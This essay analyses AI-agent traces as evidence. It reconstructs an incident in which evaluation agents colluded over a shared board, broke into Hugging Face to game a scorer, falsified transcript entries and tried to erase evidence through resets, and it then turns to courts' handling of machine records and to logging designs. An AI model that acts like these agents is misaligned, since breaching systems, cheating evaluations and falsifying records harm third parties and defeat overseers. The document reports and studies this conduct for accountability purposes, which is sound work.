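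The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can use a specified flaw to break into software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them in separate sandboxes and did not intend them to reach the internet or one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most wanted to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could get away with cheating. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private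 code repositories.

### The evidence and the terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and recorded reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. It also gave them 1.2 million message-board entries, mostly file fragments, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers questioned nine OpenAI staff. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

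The agreement covered seven questions about the agents, such as what they did, what reasons they gave and whether they tried to hide their actions. It left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had investigated and whether its planned fixes would work. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general scope and terms. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

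About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI deactivated the model after the incident, so the researchers could not query it or rerun its agents with one step changed to test a causal claim.

In Bovens's terms, the researchers could obtain information and question the actor but could not impose consequences. Most of their questions were about the agents rather than the company. They also had to ask OpenAI for each dataset, unlike air accident investigators, who control the recorders themselves.

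### Checking whether the record was complete

On their first visit, the researchers received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, they took random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

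OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. This time, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and a probable author for six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The larger dataset also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have missed this and covered only a minority of the activity.

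They had much less evidence about the period before 7 July. They saw one transcript from that time and otherwise relied on OpenAI's word that they were not missing any critical steps.

### What the records established

The researchers could reconstruct the main sequence of events. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Of the 533 agents that were active during this period and had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

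The messages also showed how agents passed work to one another. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. The researchers could follow these chains because they had nearly all the transcripts and could match messages with the agents that wrote and read them. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. They sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

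The agents' stated reasons were fairly consistent. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and marked 97 as interested in the scorer, though the researchers did not check these labels in detail. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

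This is good evidence that the agents could recognise a limit and still cross it, but weaker evidence of why they did, because recorded reasoning can leave out what influenced a model.

The researchers also could not tell from the transcripts why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July. They suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. If so, a record of each agent's own steps would show that the agent stopped but not who or what stopped it.

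### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. An ordinary OpenTelemetry span would have included them.

The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a website's response, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test also favoured stretches with many known times.

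This accuracy is enough for a general timeline but not for every question a forum might ask. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and then went ahead. If another agent had posted a veto at the last moment, an estimated time might not show whether the first agent acted before or after the veto.

A little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board was also missing from the transcripts. Some transcripts ended early. In others, the agent's sandbox had reset, erasing the latest part of its transcript and its memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later found messages there that it did not remember writing.

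The gaps might not be random, because some agents tried to trigger a reset to remove evidence of cheating. The researchers found no sign that any succeeded by 13 July, but acknowledge that a successful reset could have erased the evidence that it happened.

### False entries

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents deliberately falsified the record of an action or result. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed several known cases. The agents did this to fool the scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their transcripts for cheating, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

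Wijk and colleagues describe all the false entries they found as small tests that were easy to notice. They also found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the transcripts they used. They cannot rule out subtler falsification, but they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated attempts first. This argument is reasonable and supports using the transcripts to establish the general course of events. It is weaker support for trusting any single entry, especially if a finding depends on that entry alone.

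A tamper-evident log would have preserved these entries faithfully, because they were already false when they reached the record.

OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This may be consistent with the researchers' finding if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if OpenAI means only that agents did not alter the logs afterwards. Neither report settles the question, which an outsider would need answered before trusting either record.

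### Using AI agents to read the traces

Six days was too little time for three people to read over a thousand transcripts of this length, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The researchers read selected passages themselves, but found it hard to check the agents' work because both the evidence and the analysis were difficult to follow.

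The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. One analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission.

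GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. In the same article, Greenblatt half-jokingly calls the inquiry a "slop-vestigation".

Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes, but that they could not have done the inquiry in the time available without AI. Their method seems well suited to finding patterns across hundreds of agents, where a few wrong labels matter little. A finding against one person would need stricter checks. An investigator could have an unrelated model repeat the analysis, link each claim to the entries that support it, and read those entries herself. The researchers could not always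 do this after leaving OpenAI. They had lost track of which agent wrote one passage of reasoning.

### Two other reconstructions

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, had investigated first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The company built a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

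It published a fuller technical timeline in late July, which Willison (2026) called extremely detailed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to that version, so it was less independent than the first.

| Account | Main records | What they showed best | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Events on its own systems | What the attacker did and which credentials it reached | Whose agents they were and which model they used |
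| Wijk and colleagues | Transcripts and the message board | How the agents organised themselves and what reasons they wrote | Exact times, and whether OpenAI had responded properly |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, training and evaluation runs, and security alerts | Exact times and earlier warnings | Why staff let the evaluation continue after a warning |

The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records, without having to rely on an agent's account of its actions. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation.

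OpenAI's account and the researchers' mostly agree. They date the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials to within about a minute of each other, but OpenAI counts 14 credentials and the researchers count two, and neither explains the difference. Their start times for the message board are also seven hours apart. OpenAI's earlier time probably marks a test entry by the agent that founded the board, while the researchers counted from the board's first real message. If so, an investigator could get the exact time of the entry from the server's log, but would need the transcript to know what the entry was for.

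### Responses to the inquiry

Outsiders had been asking for an explanation since July. An earlier Fortune (2026) article reported that AI executives were calling for more details. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August, the same day as the independent report.

Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI's decision to bring in outsiders during its own investigation "sets an excellent precedent". Early access let the researchers ask for missing data, and OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a regulator with the power to demand records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

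The inquiry's narrow scope is harder to defend. Axios pointed out that it mostly covered 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen warning signs as early as May. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) found much more in the independent report than in OpenAI's, which it criticised for its lack of reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also noted what OpenAI had still not disclosed. The agreement had kept the outside researchers from judging OpenAI's decisions, so readers had to rely on the company's own account of them.

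### When anyone looked

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI found that they had taken over the software-installation system. It rebuilt the system and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

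The attack ended on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced it three days later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after another security alert.

The agents had been writing about their plans throughout. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate was made in hindsight, but it suggests that the failure was more in reading and acting on the evidence than in recording it. The transcripts cannot show why the on-call staff let the June run continue, so an investigator would have to ask the staff or find their notes.

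A much smaller incident could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose an agent sent the police a false tip through a public website, and its trace recorded the whole step. Investigating one false tip should not take months or a thousand transcripts. But a more detailed trace would do little to help anyone discover the tip sooner unless a person or an automated monitor checked the trace soon after the run.

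## Putting the record before a court

Suppose the second customer sues the retailer, and both sides want to use the trace of the run that leaked her address. The judge will want to know whether the trace bears on the dispute (relevance), whether it is what the party offering it claims it is (authenticity), and whether the software that wrote it worked properly (reliability). The other side must also have a fair chance to examine it. A trace can pass one test and fail another. If a faulty approval screen approved emails by itself, a perfectly preserved entry naming employee 17 as the approver would be authentic but false.

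### Getting a trace admitted in an American court

Relevance is rarely hard to show. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The span for opening the two files would be relevant, but the token counts probably would not.

The test for authenticity is also lenient. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. One of the retailer's engineers could explain how the harness writes spans. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records produced by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers copies. Experts usually check a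 copy by comparing its hash with the original's, so a hash chain would help.

A certificate does not establish that a record is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that the other side can still object that certified information is unreliable. The phrase "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes an October 2025 memo to the committee, which warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine records.

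A trace may also contain hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of its contents. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. American courts generally don't apply the hearsay rule to data a machine generates by itself, because under the rules only a person can make a statement. The times and tool names in a span therefore raise no hearsay problem, but the first customer's message might, and so might a reason the employee typed when she approved the email.

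Companies often rely on the business records exception in Rule 803(6). Somebody with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time of the event. The company must have kept the record as part of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the method was untrustworthy, for example because staff could edit the entries unnoticed. The employee's typed reason could meet these conditions. The first customer's message would normally have to be admitted on another basis, because she had no business duty to be accurate.

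The retailer needs this exception more than the second customer does. If she offers the employee's comment against the retailer, it usually counts as the retailer's own statement, which the hearsay rule does not exclude. A company's opponents may therefore be able to use parts of its trace more easily than the company can.

### *Palmer v. Hoffman* and routine records

The Supreme Court's decision in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) gives the debugging trace an advantage over reports written after something has gone wrong. Hoffman sued a railway after an accident at a level crossing. Two days after the accident, the train's driver had given a signed statement to a railway manager and a state official. The driver died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record, arguing that taking such statements was part of its regular business.

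The Court refused to admit the statement, contrasting it with payrolls and bills. It said the primary utility of accident reports "is in litigating, not in railroading." A railway that could introduce its own accident reports as business records could use them to prepare its defence and put it before the jury without exposing the author to cross-examination.

The retailer's engineers use the trace to fix the agent, so they have a reason to want it accurate. The harness also writes the trace before anyone complains. A report that a manager writes after receiving the second customer's letter is much more like the driver's statement.

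A record can keep its value even if somebody designed it for accountability. Later courts have mostly read *Palmer* as a warning about records whose makers had a motive to shape them. If the harness automatically logs the approval of every email as it happens, the log resembles a payroll even though its purpose is to satisfy a regulator. An extract that the retailer's lawyers choose after a complaint would be more suspect. Routine recording addresses the concern about motive but doesn't ensure that the record is complete. The retailer's default trace was entirely routine and still left out the approval.

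### Proposed Rule 707

The existing rules have a gap for some AI evidence. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 requires her to show that her methods are reliable. The rules are less clear about a witness with no expertise who just runs a tool and reports its answer. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who gives an example that no rule directly prevents, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

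In August 2025, the committee published a draft Rule 707. It would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's standards if the evidence amounted to expert testimony. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), for example, objected that it would literally cover a computer printout. Commenters disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to offer AI output without an expert to explain it.

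On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to proceed with proposed Rule 707 for the time being. It rewrote the draft to cover only the products of artificial intelligence, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October to ask whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The rule is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away.

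Even if the rule took effect, it would not apply to most of a trace. When ordinary software in the harness records that the agent called `send_email` at a certain time, no expert opinion is involved. The rule would matter more for an AI system's analysis of the trace, such as a report that the approval was the faulty step. It might also cover the result of a policy check if the check used a language model to decide whether an email contained personal data.

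The committee's draft note can already serve as a list of questions a judge might ask about such an analysis. They include what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. Several of these would have been hard to answer satisfactorily for GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts.

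The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for fabricated evidence, including text. To force an inquiry, a party would need evidence that somebody had fabricated the retailer's trace with generative AI, not just a claim that it was fake. The retailer would then have to show that the trace was more likely than not authentic. A hash it had published before the dispute would be good evidence of that. The committee saw little urgency, since only 15 judges in a federal survey reported dealing with deepfakes.

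### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office used in its British branches from about 2000, is the main warning against trusting a record because it is routine. Fujitsu supplied and supported the system. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted her. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions.

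Horizon's transaction data would have been a strong candidate for admission under *Palmer*, because the Post Office recorded it every day for business reasons, in great detail, and before it suspected any particular sub-postmaster. But the software had faults that could create shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

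Fujitsu had other records that would have helped the defendants, including a known error log in which its support staff described faults in Horizon and ways to work around them. The Post Office did not properly disclose what it and Fujitsu knew about such faults to the people it prosecuted. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial in 2010. A jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

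The Post Office resisted handing over the error log, which later became important evidence in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters. In December 2019, the judge found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose evidence, and a 2024 Act of Parliament overturned hundreds more.

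The known error log was a debugging record. If the retailer dismissed employee 17 because its trace showed a hasty approval, she would need to see equivalent records, such as bug reports about the approval screen, a list of recent changes to it, and complaints from colleagues whose approvals had also appeared by themselves. Receiving only a tidy accountability record could harm her.

### England's presumption that computers work

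English law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone offering a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without a replacement. In a passage quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), it said that, without evidence to the contrary, courts would presume "that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and it counted computers as such instruments. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption has always been questionable because the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong.

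The presumption can be rebutted. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant who shows that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden to the party relying on the software. But she usually needs the error logs to show this, and the other side holds them.

The presumption's contribution to the convictions is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Prosecutors and judges may have simply assumed that Horizon worked, without relying on a legal rule. Repealing the presumption would also do little to stop a prosecutor from hiding known faults.

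The IALS recommendations address both problems with a two-stage process. The party relying on a computer first discloses records that a well-run system should already have, such as known error logs, change logs and audit reports. It has to prove the system's reliability in more depth only if those records raise doubts. This model is sensible for agents because it does not require a full trial of the software in every minor case.

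Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform. It proposed that any change cover evidence "generated by software", such as Horizon's accounts, but exclude evidence merely captured by a device, such as emails, photographs and breathalyser readings. An agent's trace would contain both kinds of evidence. The text of the email is captured, the policy check's result is generated, and the word "approved" could be either, depending on whether it records a click or a conclusion the software drew from one.

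Several members of the House of Lords then tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill. Their February amendment would have removed the presumption in criminal cases and required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" of reliability (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government had objected to similar proposals because almost every criminal case relies on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that such pervasive evidence could not be allowed to remain above the law (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

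By the 10 March debate, attention had moved to changing the procedure rules. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer complained that this would leave in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Kidron asked for further work on the presumption once the bill had passed, and asked how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill became the Victims and Courts Act on 8 May 2026, according to the UK Parliament site. These exchanges suggest that the presumption would survive the Act, but a lawyer advising a defendant should check the Act and the current Criminal Procedure Rules.

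### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has put more pressure on the party that holds the records. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

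Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could greatly help someone who would otherwise receive a million lines of spans. Defendants can obtain evidence from claimants too.

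Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble mentions products that lack the logging the law requires, so a high-risk agent without the logging capability in Article 12 of the AI Act could fall under this second presumption once that duty starts. The defendant can rebut either presumption. The claimant must still prove her damage and, normally, that the defect caused it, although Article 10 eases the burden of proving causation in some cases.

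The directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. Discrimination or a loss of privacy is not enough by itself. The second customer would therefore have to rely on the GDPR unless the leak led to one of the listed harms, such as an injury in an attack by a former partner who learned her address.

Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a supplier that deleted its traces after 30 days, before anyone complained, could say that it had nothing to disclose. Courts will have to decide whether the presumption can apply to such a supplier. This will come up often if traces last only weeks, because a claimant usually has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer.

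Because this is a directive, member states have to write it into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. Claimants need to check whether their country's law is in force and how its courts handle disclosure. If a country misses the deadline, someone suing a private company generally can't rely on the directive itself, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

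### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A dispute over crash data in Florida shows why a claimant might need such a presumption. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla with Autopilot driver assistance on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured.

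The plaintiffs needed to know what the car's software had detected before the crash. They accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the final seconds, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Tesla had denied having the data, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert found it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. According to court records described in Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026), the plaintiffs used the recovered data at trial, although Tesla challenged how they had extracted it.

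In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla maintains that a distracted driver caused the crash and says a pre-trial agreement would cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and includes a 9 July brief urging the court to throw out the verdict.

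We can't tell from the verdict how much the missing data influenced the jurors, who also had to weigh Autopilot's design and how Tesla had marketed it. The case is better evidence of why access to the data matters. The plaintiffs could look for the data independently because the car's computer still existed. The second customer has no such device to examine, so if the retailer told her that no trace survived, she would need another company's records to show otherwise.

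### The incentive to record less

These cases give a company's lawyers a reason to dislike detailed traces. The company may have to disclose them, its opponents can easily use them, and a jury may see the worst sentence in them. The company could respond by recording less, having lawyers supervise its analysis of failures, or deleting records early.

There is evidence for each response, though it comes mostly from emails, meetings and reports. In 2013, the Post Office started weekly calls to collect problems with Horizon. Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised it, then learned that somebody had ordered the minutes destroyed, and that staff had been told that anything not minuted would not have to be disclosed. He warned the Post Office in writing that this was wrong. In 2023, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, which disappeared after 24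 hours by default, despite its duty to keep evidence. He let the jury assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is the closest to the retailer's situation. It drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers managing the response to a data breach often told investigators not to write a formal report, or to leave out recommendations. They did this to keep the findings confidential under legal privilege, but it also left the company's own staff less able to learn from the breach.

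Privilege offers limited help in withholding a trace. It protects communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation, but not the underlying facts or records that a company would have made anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons. The trace is even more clearly a business record than that report. The retailer's lawyers would have a better chance of protecting the engineers' written opinions about the trace.

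The incentive also works differently for software. An employee who fears a lawsuit has to decide what to leave out of each message. The harness doesn't withhold records to avoid a lawsuit, but one manager can remove millions of them at once by changing a sampling rate or retention period. She may have a respectable reason, such as privacy or cost.

Still, engineers can't fix an agent whose failures they can't see, and the retailer may need the trace to defend itself. A company is therefore unlikely to stop recording tool calls and errors altogether. It is more likely to drop what engineers can manage without and opponents would most like to read, such as recorded reasoning, old traces and candid comments on failed runs. Nobody has yet measured whether agent operators do this.

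### Remedies and their limits

A legal hold is the usual defence against early deletion. In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. The second customer's complaint might trigger this duty. The retailer would then have to suspend deletion of the spans, the separately stored text and any encryption keys, and ask its suppliers to do the same. It should also save the versions of the prompts, policy check and approval screen that were in use, because the trace may be hard to interpret without them. A broad hold can keep other people's private data for years, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs showed.

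If the company loses electronic records that it should have preserved and nothing can replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the judge to repair the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable or giving judgment against the company, require proof that it intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. This protects a company that makes an honest mistake, but a careless company may also face only a light penalty. Intent is also hard to prove when a program deletes the records.

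A hold also comes too late for anything already deleted, and Rule 37(e) does not punish a company for failing to create a record. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that companies commonly have retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following such a policy is not ordinarily wrongful. The retailer could therefore set a seven-day retention limit before any dispute and usually face no penalty. Only a duty to make and keep certain records, such as California's four-year rule, closes this gap.

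The adverse presumption in the EU directive is stronger in one respect, because the claimant does not have to prove why the defendant failed to disclose. A defendant is therefore unlikely to gain by withholding a trace. But if companies could lose a case because one field was missing, they might store everyone's messages to protect themselves. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only to records that the law or the company's own published policy required it to keep.

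Other remedies are meant to make recording less dangerous. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already prevents a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove negligence. If the retailer changed its file tool after the leak to return only a town name, the second customer could not use the change to prove that the retailer had been negligent, though she could use it for some other purposes. The rule therefore gives debugging some protection, but it does not generally cover the analysis that led to the fix.

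Protected safety reporting would go further, as the rules on cockpit recordings do in aviation. American hospitals have a version that might suit agents better. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to an approved safety organisation, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record. A similar law for agents could protect the engineers' discussion of why the leak happened while leaving the trace available to the second customer.

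The Horizon case is the objection to this. Fujitsu's known error log consisted of engineers' analysis, and a law protecting such analysis could have kept the log from Misra as effectively as the Post Office did. Any protection should therefore exclude records of known faults, and it should end when a company uses a trace against an individual.

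## Choosing between one store, two stores and one capture with separate views

The retailer's engineers, a regulator, a court and the second customer may all need some record of the run that leaked her address. The retailer could keep everything in one store that they all use. It could run two separate recording systems, one for debugging and one for accountability. Or it could capture each event once and send different parts to different readers. The third design suits the retailer best, although it has a weakness that two independent records would avoid.

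### A single store

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes reusable components for agent software, one of which writes every action to a single audit trail meant for compliance, debugging and trust. This component runs before and after each action, and when an action fails. An operator that relies on one such trail builds and pays for it once. Its engineers also read the trail every day, so they would soon notice if it stopped recording tool calls. A separate accountability record that nobody opens until a customer complains could be broken for months.

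*Traccia*, whose authors work for the company that makes the platform, builds governance directly on the engineers' telemetry. The platform collects ordinary OpenTelemetry spans, removes personal details that match known patterns, and adds hashes of inputs and outputs, along with labels for the relevant articles of the AI Act. In the paper's example, an assistant recommends whether to approve loans. A reviewer examines the trace and records a decision, and the platform exports the run history, the review and any incidents as one evidence package. The developers need to add only a few lines of code to the assistant.

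*AI Trust OS* reuses telemetry from LangSmith and Datadog, two commercial monitoring services, to find unregistered AI systems. In a trial on one company's systems, a related check found a custom model running in production without a documented owner or risk classification. This is a good use of data that engineers already collect, because a company can't answer for an AI system it doesn't know about.

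The same trial also illustrates the main danger of a single store. In 2,847 traces, the software found 112 apparent full names, 43 email addresses, 19 phone numbers and seven Australian tax file numbers, all unredacted. (It must have searched the text to find them, although *AI Trust OS* describes its checks as limited to metadata.) One company's traces can't establish how common this is. But engineers need broad access to traces, and in a single store that access includes whatever customers typed.

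Routine deletion is the other danger. Even *Traccia* stores reviews and incident records in a separate database from the raw traces, which a scheduled task deletes after a period set by the customer's billing plan. A bank on a plan with short retention might still have the reviewer's approval of a loan recommendation after losing the trace she reviewed.

A single store is reasonable for an agent that handles no personal data and affects nobody outside the team, such as one that tidies up test code. The retailer's agent does not meet these conditions.

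### What telemetry leaves unanswered

Solozobov considers telemetry necessary but not sufficient for accountability. His Decision Evidence Maturity Model starts with a question about a particular decision and checks whether each of seven properties can be recovered from the record, including who acted and with what authority, which policy applied, and what state the action left behind. The model rates each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable, unrecoverable or opaque, and has a further category for conflicting records.

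He tested the method on 140 simulated scenarios. Average scores for agents ranged from 53.6%, when several agents worked across separate systems, to 94.3%, when a person approved an agent's steps within one system. Conventional decision software scored 100%. He wrote both the scenarios and the scoring rules, so he presents the results as a feasibility test, not validation.

He also scored the public account of each of the three destructive coding-agent incidents at 57.1%. Even that score is generous, because the method gives full marks for the model's reasoning without trying to recover it. Leaving reasoning out lowers the score to 50%.

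The simulated scenarios also illustrate his container fallacy. A checklist that accepted any log from a firewall between the agent and its tools would have passed every scenario, even though the available evidence fully established the state after the action in only 54.3% of them.

Shi and DiFranzo found a similar gap in what people publish about agents. They reviewed 63 documents from 2020 or later. Each had to describe a system that does more than answer a single prompt, and give enough detail to assess at least two functions. The table gives their results for six functions. Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.

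| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
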